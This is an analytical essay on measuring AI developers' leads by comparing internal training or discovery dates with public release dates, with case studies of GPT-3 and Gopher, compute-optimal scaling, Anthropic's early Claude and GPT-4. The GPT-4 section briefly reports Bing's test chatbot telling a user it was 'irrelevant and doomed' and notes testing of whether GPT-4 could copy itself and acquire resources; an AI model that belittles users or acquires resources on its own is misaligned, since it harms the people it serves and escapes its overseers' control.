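# Internal discovery dates and public release dates in measuring AI developers' leads

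## Which dates can mark the start and end of an AI lead

An AI developer's lead over a rival is the time between the day the developer has a model or technique and the day the rival has a comparable one. Estimates of these leads matter to forecasters, and to governments considering whether they could slow their own companies without falling behind other countries. Most estimates use public release dates because anyone can look them up. But developers usually have a model for weeks or months before they release it, and the delay varies by company and model. Measuring from release dates can therefore make a lead seem shorter or longer than it was, or even make the wrong developer seem ahead.

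### From first experiment to public release

A hypothetical example shows which events could mark the start of a lead. In January, a few researchers at a company get a small neural network to do something no model has done before, and the company decides to repeat the result at full scale. It starts with pretraining, in which a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Pretraining ends in May. The company then post-trains the network until July on material such as worked examples or problems with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. Post-training is also when a developer can turn a language model into a reasoning model, by training it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The developer does this with reinforcement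 learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good result.

In August, the company's staff start using the finished model in their own work. Outside testers get access in September after agreeing to keep it confidential. The company announces the model in October and releases it to the public in November.

An internal date is the day a developer first had the thing in question, and it means little unless we specify which event counts. The invented company has three possible internal dates: first demonstration (January), end of training (July) and first internal use (August). Its disclosure date, when outsiders could first learn from the developer that the model existed and worked, is in October, and its release date is in November. The holding time runs from the chosen internal date to the release date, so it is ten months from first demonstration, four from the end of training or three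 from first internal use.

The end of training and the first internal use can each have more than one date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A model that finished pretraining in May may therefore gain the ability in question only in July, and "the end of training" could mean either month. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed once it does privileged tasks such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. If staff first tried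 a model in July and began using it for research in September, its internal deployment began in July under the first definition and in September under the second.

Public release may also come long after internal use begins, or never. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. It also cites a mathematics model that OpenAI announced months before any planned release. Some models are never released, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers this possibility as well as the usual case, in which a company uses a model internally and releases it later.

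Leads matter most among frontier models, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines them by capability, with no threshold for size or training computation and a boundary that moves as the technology advances. A model that a company keeps internal for eight months can therefore be a frontier model on its internal discovery date but not on its public release date.

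### The lag identity

The release lag is the time from the leader's release date to the follower's. The internal lag is the time from the leader's internal date to the follower's date for the same kind of internal event. A line of algebra connects them. Write *a* for the leader's internal date and *A* for its release date, and *b* and *B* for the follower's. The leader's holding time is *A* − *a*, the follower's is *B* − *b*, and

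*b* − *a* = (*B* − *A*) + (*A* − *a*) − (*B* − *b*),

since *A* and *B* each cancel on the right. In words:

internal lag = release lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

The invented figures below keep the release lag at six months throughout and change only the holding times.

| Situation | Release lag | Leader's holding time | Follower's holding time | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
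| Equal holding times | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Leader holds longer | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Follower holds longer | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Follower holds much longer | 6 months | 2 months | 9 months | −1 month |

Long holding times don't distort the estimate if both companies have them. The release lag is half the true lead in the second row and three times the true lead in the third. In the last row, the company that released second had the model first.

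Often only one of the two holding times is known, and the identity then gives a bound. Because holding times cannot be negative, the internal lag is at most the release lag plus the leader's holding time, and at least the release lag minus the follower's holding time. These bounds are useful because many internal dates are censored, meaning they are known only to lie before, after or between certain days.

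Both internal dates must refer to the same kind of event. If a hypothetical company first demonstrated a capability in January and first used it internally in August, comparing those dates would show a seven-month gap even though only one company is involved.

There is little reason to expect holding times to be equal across developers, or to stay equal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve interviewees mentioned the wish to keep an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use for its own research or for customers. Ten said the need for revenue and investors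 pushes companies towards release. These pressures affect rich and poor companies differently. The sample leans towards people who already take automated AI research seriously, since the interviewers recruited partly from papers and workshops on the subject and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk. The count is therefore weak evidence about how common long holds will become, though the reasons interviewees gave depend less on who was sampled.

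The release lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, judged by an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's. The lag also varies with the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The choice of criterion or test can therefore shift the measured lag by two to four months, which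 is as long as many holding times.

Epoch AI also warns that its figure may understate the gap, because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The time they keep a model unreleased is the leader's holding time in the identity. Developers of open-weight models may also hold theirs back for a while, and any such delay pushes the figure toward overstating the gap.

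### Finding it alone and matching it once known

The length of a lead can mean either how long rivals would have needed to achieve the same result on their own, or how long they need once they know it can be done.

Suppose the invented company's rival first demonstrates the same technique in April of the following year, 15 months after the company did. The rival learns that the technique works only when the company announces it in October, nine months into this internal lag, and matches it six months later. The rival's unaided search would therefore have taken more than nine months, but nobody can say how much more, because the announcement cut it short. The 15-month lag correctly measures the lead, but it doesn't show how long the rival would have needed on its own or how long it took to match the technique after disclosure.

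Measuring how long unaided rivals take requires starting at the leader's internal date, preferably that of its first demonstration, and ending at the rival's first demonstration. It also requires independent discovery, so the rival must have reached the technique without learning of the leader's success through disclosure, a leak or copied outputs. A leak to the press is not a disclosure, because the developer did not make it, but rivals' work after the leak no longer counts as independent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways an actor denied access to a model can still get an equivalent: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors. Only independent development is relevant to how long unaided rivals take.

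Matching time after disclosure runs from the disclosure date to the date the rival matches the result internally. If the leader announced the result before releasing it, counting from the release makes rivals look too fast, because they were already working to match it. Counting to the rival's release makes the rival look too slow by however long it held its result before releasing it.

Knowing about an advance appears to help other developers catch up. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and deploys it, and the others identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reaches a compatible view from case studies of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. It concludes that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than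 any other factor to speed up the development of comparable models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seem to have lacked the insight that such models were useful and that scaling them up would predictably improve them. The study's guess is that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other after six months, though the 90% interval is wide, from 1 to 18 months.

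*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the difference between a follower's calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and its catch-up time (how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped). In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If research speed is constant, a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months imply that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Without diffusion, the follower would move at about a fifth of its initial pace and need about 29 months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

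Those inputs come from a worked example, not from measurement. The example is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the calendar lag between four and eight months. If catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies about 67 months of unaided work and an eight-month lag implies about 19 (calculated from Gan's equations). An error of a few months in the measured lag can therefore change the estimate of how long unaided rivals would need by years.

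### How far to trust an internal date

Dated company documents are the only common source that can give an exact day, but most are less precise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, according to its report on the model's testing and risks, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That date is precise only to the month, and it marks neither the end of training nor first internal use. Companies also choose what such documents include. Charnock and colleagues find no standard procedure for public reporting on internally deployed models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use without specifying what a company must make public. Companies also have a commercial reason to stay silent, since competitors would like to hear of a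 new pretraining run well before release.

The date when outside testers get access to a model is the latest day on which its developer could have first had a working version. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received its first checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in development) of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI therefore had some version of GPT-5 for at least 28 days before release, and may have had that version since the spring. The UK's AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but those seven days are only a minimum for how long Anthropic had the model, because they are counted from when it gave testers access.

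A checkpoint may also differ from the model later released to the public. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the launch on 5 February. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that many developers don't disclose how long testing lasted. Its research was done by an AI model and spot-checked by hand, so any important date should be checked against the original document.

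Press reports from unnamed sources usually give a rough month. If the report is true, its publication date is also the latest possible date for the event. The main problem is that readers may misunderstand what happened, for example by taking a source's account of a small successful experiment to mean that a finished model existed. Leaks also overrepresent successes, since people seldom tell reporters about failed runs. People interviewed by Field and colleagues named insider leaks and a culture of boasting among the pressures that spread word of new capabilities.

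Staff recollections come from well-informed people. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. That estimate is about knowledge in general, so it is weak evidence of how well staff remember dates. Someone who recalls "having the model" in the autumn may be thinking of the first impressive demonstration or of the day their own team got access, which can be months apart. Recollections are probably more reliable for the order of events than for the month, and accounts from two people on different teams are more useful than accounts from two people on the same team.

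Executives know the most about internal dates, but they also have the most to gain from the dates they give. A chief executive can give an exact date but more often gives a round number of months, which leaves a range of possible days. The executive also chooses which event to date. Executives may prefer an early date because it lengthens a leader's apparent lead, helps a developer that rivals accuse of copying, and makes the period of safety testing look longer. A company that wants to seem fast has a reason to prefer a later date and may count only from the end of post-training. An executive's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as an admission that a competitor had the result first.

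## GPT-3 and the comparable models that rivals had not published

Publication dates overstate a developer's lead when a follower has already matched it but has not said so publicly. GPT-3 is a useful early case because DeepMind, a research company in the same corporate group as Google, later published when it had trained a comparable model, Gopher. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021. Those dates alone would put DeepMind 19 months behind (lags here are in whole calendar months).

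### When DeepMind had Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020. That is a little over 38 days, so even a run that started on 1 November would have finished no earlier than about 9 December. The end of training is therefore a censored date, but it is known to within about three weeks, which is unusually precise for an unreleased model.

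Gopher finished training seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. If DeepMind started work only after reading the paper, it took seven months to match GPT-3 after disclosure. The dates of the training data don't show whether it started then or earlier. DeepMind gathered the text over several months of 2020 and was still collecting web pages and computer code in November, the month training began. If the project began before May, DeepMind worked out part of the approach on its own. Either way, seven months is short enough to fit Rethink Priorities' view that DeepMind mainly lacked the insight that such a model was worth building.

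The internal lag also depends on when OpenAI finished training GPT-3. OpenAI must have finished before it published the paper, so the gap between the end of GPT-3's training and the end of Gopher's is at least seven months. In a comment on Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), the writer Gwern recalls that GPT-3's training stopped around December 2019. He was an outside observer and said he was relying on memory, so the date could easily be wrong by a few months. If the date is right, the internal lag is 12 months and OpenAI held its result for five months before disclosing it. DeepMind held its own for 12. DeepMind said it would not make Gopher public, so the lag identity has to use disclosure dates in place of release dates: 19 + 5 − 12 = 12.

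| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | 19 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | End of Gopher's training, December 2020 | 7 months |
| End of GPT-3's training, about December 2019 (Gwern's recollection) | End of Gopher's training, December 2020 | 12 months |

All of this assumes that Gopher matched GPT-3, and on most measures it was better. Gopher had 280 billion parameters (weights) to GPT-3's 175 billion. Both models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so training Gopher took roughly 1.6 times as much computation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Rae and colleagues also found that Gopher predicted text better than GPT-3 on 16 of 18 collections. Gopher was weaker in mathematics, scoring 23.7% on high-school questions, below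 the 28.1% of the best earlier language model.

Because Gopher outperformed GPT-3, a partly trained Gopher may have matched it before the run ended, so seven months is closer to a maximum than an exact figure. But DeepMind may not have known in December 2020 how good its model was. The paper covers 152 tests, and some of them, including the large collaborative benchmark BIG-bench, didn't exist when DeepMind assembled the training data. Part of the year between training and publication probably went into this testing, so the holding time probably wasn't a full year of deliberate secrecy.

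Whatever a developer's reason for not publishing a model, outsiders could not account for it in their forecasts. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any system would reach, averaging 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. They expected a score like Gopher's between those dates, but DeepMind had finished training Gopher nine months before they made the forecast.

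### The rivals that did publish

Other models of GPT-3's size appeared while Gopher was still unpublished. The first one Rae and colleagues mention is Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. AI21 opened it to users in the summer of 2021, 14 or 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. Microsoft and Nvidia then announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and scored slightly higher than Gopher on three common-sense tests. Both DeepMind papers deal mainly with models trained on English, so a comparable Chinese or Korean model could have come earlier.

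DeepMind matched GPT-3 within seven months, but an observer in the autumn of 2021 would have named AI21 as the first company to do so and put OpenAI's lead at over a year, about twice the actual interval. AI21's model, Jurassic-1, wasn't a clear improvement on GPT-3. Rae and colleagues credit it with generally predicting text better, but Gwern had never heard anyone call it noticeably better in use. He attributed OpenAI's slow pace after GPT-3 to a lack of competition, because everyone with a plausibly competitive model was keeping it unreleased. If he was right, the public record reflected the market fairly well, even though it was a poor guide to which companies could build such models.

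### Compute-optimal scaling

A company can withhold a technique as well as a model, and an unpublished technique leaves even less evidence for outsiders to find. In March 2022, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), on how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger model and more training text. The paper found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on fewer than two.

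DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text. Using the same amount of computation, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Until then, developers had followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is and normally shrinks during training. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took readings partway through. This made short training look worse than it would have been with a schedule of the right length, and so made extra text look less valuable.

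DeepMind evidently didn't know this in November 2020, or it would have trained Gopher differently. It had some hint by December 2021, when Rae and colleagues remarked that Gopher fell short of the trend set by their smaller models and may have been undertrained. DeepMind therefore discovered this internally sometime in the 16 months between November 2020 and March 2022.

In the essay on insider information cited earlier, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research states that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these scaling laws before DeepMind published them. He often talks to company staff and sometimes hears things that sound like leaks, so he could well have learned this from someone who was there. But he makes the claim in one sentence and gives no source, date or name. Later in the essay he lists the scaling laws among important secrets "that one company had", which is hard to reconcile with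 two other companies knowing them. He also doesn't explain how those people knew, so they may have heard about the laws from someone at DeepMind instead of discovering them independently. Neither company seems to have published a dated account of its own.

The claim is technically plausible because testing the old rule took little computation. In one comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train two models, one about the size Kaplan's rule recommended and a smaller one about the size their own rule recommended. The smaller model did better. Each run took less than 0.2% of the computation used to train Gopher. A company that already doubted the old rule could have repeated this comparison without building a large model or telling many people. Establishing the new rule took far more work, since the full study used over 400 models, but most of those were also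 small.

*Is the scaling race finally on*, written a week after the DeepMind paper, observed that developers had replicated GPT-3 repeatedly but nobody had gone far beyond its size and published the results, and suggested that the new scaling laws explained this. Private knowledge of the laws would fit that pattern, but so would a shortage of money or chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, with three times GPT-3's parameters, doesn't fit the pattern well, so the observation adds little to Shlegeris's claim.

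If the claim is true, DeepMind had no lead over OpenAI or Anthropic on this technique by the day it published, and one of them may have had it first. OpenAI would have discovered it between Kaplan's paper in early 2020 and March 2022, a range that includes all of DeepMind's window. An analyst who looked for the first models that OpenAI or Anthropic visibly trained by the new rule would find that both companies followed DeepMind. But a later model's ratio is a poor guide to when its developer learned the rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the 20-to-1 ratio minimises error only for a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

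### Anthropic's first Claude

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seemed to put OpenAI well ahead in chatbots. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, a release lag of four months. But Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a profile for *TIME*, that Anthropic had finished training a version of Claude in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, worried about the consequences of releasing it, and Anthropic kept it internal.

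Amodei has since given his own account on an Indian podcast, where, according to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) adds that he called the decision "very commercially expensive". The story makes Anthropic look capable and responsible, so he has reason to tell it and to prefer an early date. Perrigo's more specific date probably also comes from people at Anthropic, so the two accounts are probably not independent. But they agree on the order of events, and the claim that an early version existed before November 2022 is fairly modest.

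If Anthropic finished training Claude between June and August 2022, it held the model for seven to nine months before release. By the lag identity, OpenAI's internal lead equals its four-month public lead, minus those seven to nine months, plus however long OpenAI had a chatbot as good as ChatGPT before releasing it. Without that last figure, the identity shows only that Anthropic had its chatbot at most five months before OpenAI did. OpenAI was ahead only if it had held a finished ChatGPT for more than three to five months before release.

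OpenAI may have had the model underlying ChatGPT by about March 2022. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, and Robert_AIZI notes that OpenAI, writing in March 2023, dated that model's training to a year earlier. Counting from then to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had a finished chatbot, puts OpenAI three to five months ahead, almost the same as the release lag. But this makes OpenAI's lead look larger than it was, because Anthropic must have had its own underlying model before it had a chatbot.

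ChatGPT's apparent four-month lead could therefore have been roughly accurate, or Anthropic could have been a few months ahead. The answer depends on an OpenAI date that neither account of Claude gives, and on how good the early Claude was. Perrigo describes it as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, but Anthropic had more than half a year to improve it before the public could compare it with ChatGPT.

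Even if Anthropic did have the better chatbot that summer, it didn't necessarily lead the field. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful such models were, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, by August 2022. A participant in the forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* asked whether Claude was ahead of the public state of the art but not of models companies were keeping private.

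### Why silent followers are harder to find

A leader that keeps a model quiet usually has something new to show when it finally releases the model, so reporters and rivals want to know how long the company has had it, and staff like to say they were first. Few people ask when a follower's model finished training if it was also kept quiet, because the public has already seen a model of that kind by the time the follower publishes. Gopher's training dates are known in detail because Rae and colleagues estimated the run's carbon emissions and needed to know how much electricity the data centre had used and when.

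The follower may also never publish its comparable model. Chinchilla appeared three months after the Gopher paper and was smaller and better. If DeepMind had waited those three months, it would have had much less reason to write up Gopher separately. Chinchilla might then have been its first published model comparable to GPT-3, and its apparent lag would have been 22 months instead of 19.

When a company matches the leader but doesn't publish its model, the next company to publish a match is recorded as the first follower, as AI21 was. The earliest published match can't come before the earliest match overall, so for a given leader's date, leaving out unpublished models can only make the lead look longer. Adding more published models to the comparison doesn't remove this error unless one of them was the first match.

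Techniques are a partial exception, because a silent leader can be just as hard to detect. If OpenAI worked out compute-optimal scaling before DeepMind did, it was the leader, but it had nothing new to announce once DeepMind had published. Companies do sometimes disclose unpublished work years later when it reflects well on them, as Amodei's account of Claude shows.

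## GPT-4: trained by August 2022, released in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and, unusually, also disclosed when its training ended. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on testing and risks published with the model, gives the date as August 2022. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, usually counted as the first rival model to pass GPT-4, came out on 4 March 2024. OpenAI's lead was therefore about 12 months between releases, or 18 to 19 months from the end of GPT-4's training to Claude's release. The longer figure overstates the lead by however long Anthropic held Claude after training it. It also depends on what OpenAI meant by finishing training.

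### Six months, eight months and the calendar

OpenAI gave the month training ended but not the day. It therefore held GPT-4 for between 195 days (if training ended on 31 August) and 225 days (if it ended on 1 August) before release, or roughly six and a half to seven and a half months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model that August, and it had been working on the model and its release plans since early in the month. This could mean training ended in the first days of August, but it doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also tested some checkpoints before the run was over.

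OpenAI's own figures for how long it worked on safety don't exactly match the interval between training and release. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives six months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models, quotes the same passage with "eight months" instead. OpenAI apparently revised the number, and it adds in a footnote to the six-month version that some safety work began even earlier.

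Eight months is longer than the time from any day in August to 14 March, but it matches the number of calendar months from August to March, counting both. Six months before the release was mid-September, so the six-month figure may be rounded down, or it may refer to work that started after training ended. OpenAI's launch announcement fits the second explanation, since it says OpenAI spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, which means training it to follow instructions, stick to facts and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI could have finished the main training run in August, spent a few weeks recruiting testers and started most of the alignment work in September. That order would fit all the figures, though OpenAI gives no start date for the alignment work.

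These figures don't measure how long OpenAI delayed a finished product. OpenAI would have had to do some of the work to make GPT-4 usable even if it had wanted to release it as soon as possible. But the company names the risk of speeding up a race between developers as one reason it took six months, so at least part of the wait may have been deliberate.

### Whether August is the right start

The best reason to count from August is that most of GPT-4's measured ability came from pretraining. OpenAI ran standard benchmarks on the base model, which is the model before post-training. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Gopher had scored 60.0%. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and the best comparable result from a language model outside OpenAI was 70.7%. On multiple-choice exams, the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one. OpenAI doesn't date these tests, but if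 pretraining ended in August, OpenAI had a model far ahead of anything its rivals had published by then.

OpenAI also had a good idea of the result before training ended. Shortly after training began, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Before training finished, it also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a set of programming tasks, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation. A lead in knowing how to build such a model may therefore have started before August 2022. LifeArchitect.ai estimates that training began in May 2022.

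In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, recalls that OpenAI showed Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, and he calls it "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, placed the demonstration "early last summer", according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. That suggests June or July rather than August, so Microsoft may have seen a checkpoint from an unfinished run. Both men had a reason to praise the model because they were promoting a product built on it, but the demonstration did lead Microsoft to redesign its search engine.

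The case against dating GPT-4 to August is that OpenAI did not yet have the product it would release. The base model needed carefully worded prompts even to answer questions. The outside experts found it hard to use for testing, so OpenAI focused its safety analysis on two later versions: GPT-4-early, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-4-launch, trained further to be helpful and harmless.

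OpenAI continued training GPT-4 well after August 2022. It improved the model using feedback from ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November, so at least some of GPT-4's post-training took place after that date. OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test of GPT-4-launch, the released version, on 10 March 2023. It therefore finished that version in the 14 weeks between those dates, and may have had it for as little as four days before release.

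The later training changed the model's tone and also raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it used only earlier versions. OpenAI says the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to those tests.

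"Finished training" most likely refers to pretraining, since OpenAI used the phrase for a point before its work with ChatGPT feedback. If so, August 2022 is the right date from which to measure a lead in building large models, but it is too early for measuring a lead in chatbots. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had been using GPT-4 internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but didn't say when this began. The date of first internal use is therefore censored, with an upper limit of 14 March 2023.

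### GPT-4 under another name

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks, which was as long as it had been open, had used an early version of GPT-4 (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). Until that day, GeekWire wrote, the connection was "largely assumed but never confirmed".

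If a release date is the first day the public could use a model, GPT-4's was arguably 7 February, when Microsoft started offering it in Bing. But Microsoft let people in gradually, and it had customised the model for search, so this was not the version OpenAI released in March. Microsoft also combined the model with a system called Prometheus, which ran searches and passed it the results, so users couldn't easily tell which parts of a good answer came from GPT-4 and which from the search results.

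An even earlier date comes from India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a complaint about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney" on a Microsoft support forum, dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT opened. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in its Indian tests and confirmed it only after *The New Yorker* published an investigation. Microsoft had reportedly gone ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the tests informally after a board meeting.

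Microsoft's confirmation doesn't show which model the person who complained in November was using. Microsoft had reportedly tested a chatbot under the same codename in India in late 2021, months before GPT-4 finished training, so the name alone can't identify the model. November is a plausible early date for public use, but it deserves less weight than 7 February.

Bing's behaviour is also evidence of how far post-training had progressed. When a user in India threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that the user was "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Users of the February preview had similar exchanges. Microsoft found that very long conversations could confuse the model and lead to an unintended tone, so it limited their length. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business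 Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

All this suggests that GPT-4 was not ready for general release in November, and perhaps not in early February. But Microsoft may have started from an older version than OpenAI had by then, and its own changes may have caused some of Bing's problems. OpenAI could have had a much better-behaved chatbot internally while Bing was insulting users. Bing's behavior is therefore better evidence that post-training was difficult than of when OpenAI succeeded at it.

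### The lead over Claude 3 Opus

Counting to the release of Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 gives four different leads, depending on the starting date.

| Start of the count | Date | Time to Claude 3 Opus's release |
|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-4's training | August 2022 | 18 to 19 months |
| Complaint about Bing's test chatbot in India | 23 November 2022 | 15 months |
| Preview of the new Bing | 7 February 2023 | 13 months |
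| Release of GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 12 months |

The release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 is comparable to the release of GPT-4, not to the end of GPT-4's training. The figure of 18 to 19 months counts OpenAI's post-training, safety testing and launch preparations as part of its lead, although Anthropic had to do the same kind of work before releasing Claude 3 Opus.

The lag identity corrects this by subtracting the time between the end of Claude's training and its release. Without a training date from Anthropic, that time has to be assumed.

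| Assumed holding time for Claude 3 Opus | Lead from end of training to end of training |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 to 18 months |
| 3 months | 15 to 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 to 13 months |

A holding time of one month is probably too short if "end of training" means the end of pretraining, as it most likely does for GPT-4. Evidence from other models of the time suggests a longer period. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside testers had snapshots of GPT-4o about two and a half months before OpenAI launched it in May 2024, some of them from before training had finished. Anthropic reportedly held its first Claude for more than half a year. A holding time of three to six months would put OpenAI's lead at 12 to 16 months, so the lead measured by release dates may be about right or a few months too short.

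Claude 3 Opus's version number contains the date 29 February 2024, four days before the model's release and far too late to be the end of pretraining. It is more comparable to 10 March 2023, when OpenAI tested the launch version of GPT-4, also four days before release. The two dates are 356 days apart, exactly as far apart as the releases. Dates from the last week before a launch are technically internal, but they add almost nothing to the release dates.

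The lead between releases also depended on a decision that had little to do with who could build what. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race between developers, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would slow it down. OpenAI released the model in March anyway. If it had waited until mid-September 2023 and Anthropic had kept to the same schedule, the release lag would have been under six months instead of 12, with no change in when either company finished training. (Anthropic might have moved more slowly without GPT-4 to respond to, which is roughly what the forecasters expected of the field.)

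If Google's Gemini Ultra counts as the first model to pass GPT-4, the release lag falls to 11 months. Google announced Ultra on 6 December 2023, with its own test results putting it ahead of GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and opened it to paying users on 8 February 2024. The announcement date matters more for the internal lag, because Google must have finished training Ultra before then. OpenAI's lead over Google, counted from the end of GPT-4's training, was therefore at most 15 to 16 months. Outsiders couldn't check Google's results until February, though, and a small advantage on tests the company chose is weaker evidence of passing GPT-4 than sustained public use.

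All these leads are over GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023. They do not measure how Anthropic or Google compared with whatever OpenAI had internally by early 2024.

### What rivals could learn before the release

GPT-4 was never completely secret before its release. Microsoft had seen the model by the summer of 2022, and OpenAI eventually involved more than 50 outside experts. In *Microsoft opens up about Prometheus, the model powering Bing Chat*, Kniskern recalls early rumours that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. From 7 February 2023, a rival's employees could try the model themselves if they got into the Bing preview. About two weeks later, Ribas wrote publicly that OpenAI had a model much more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT.

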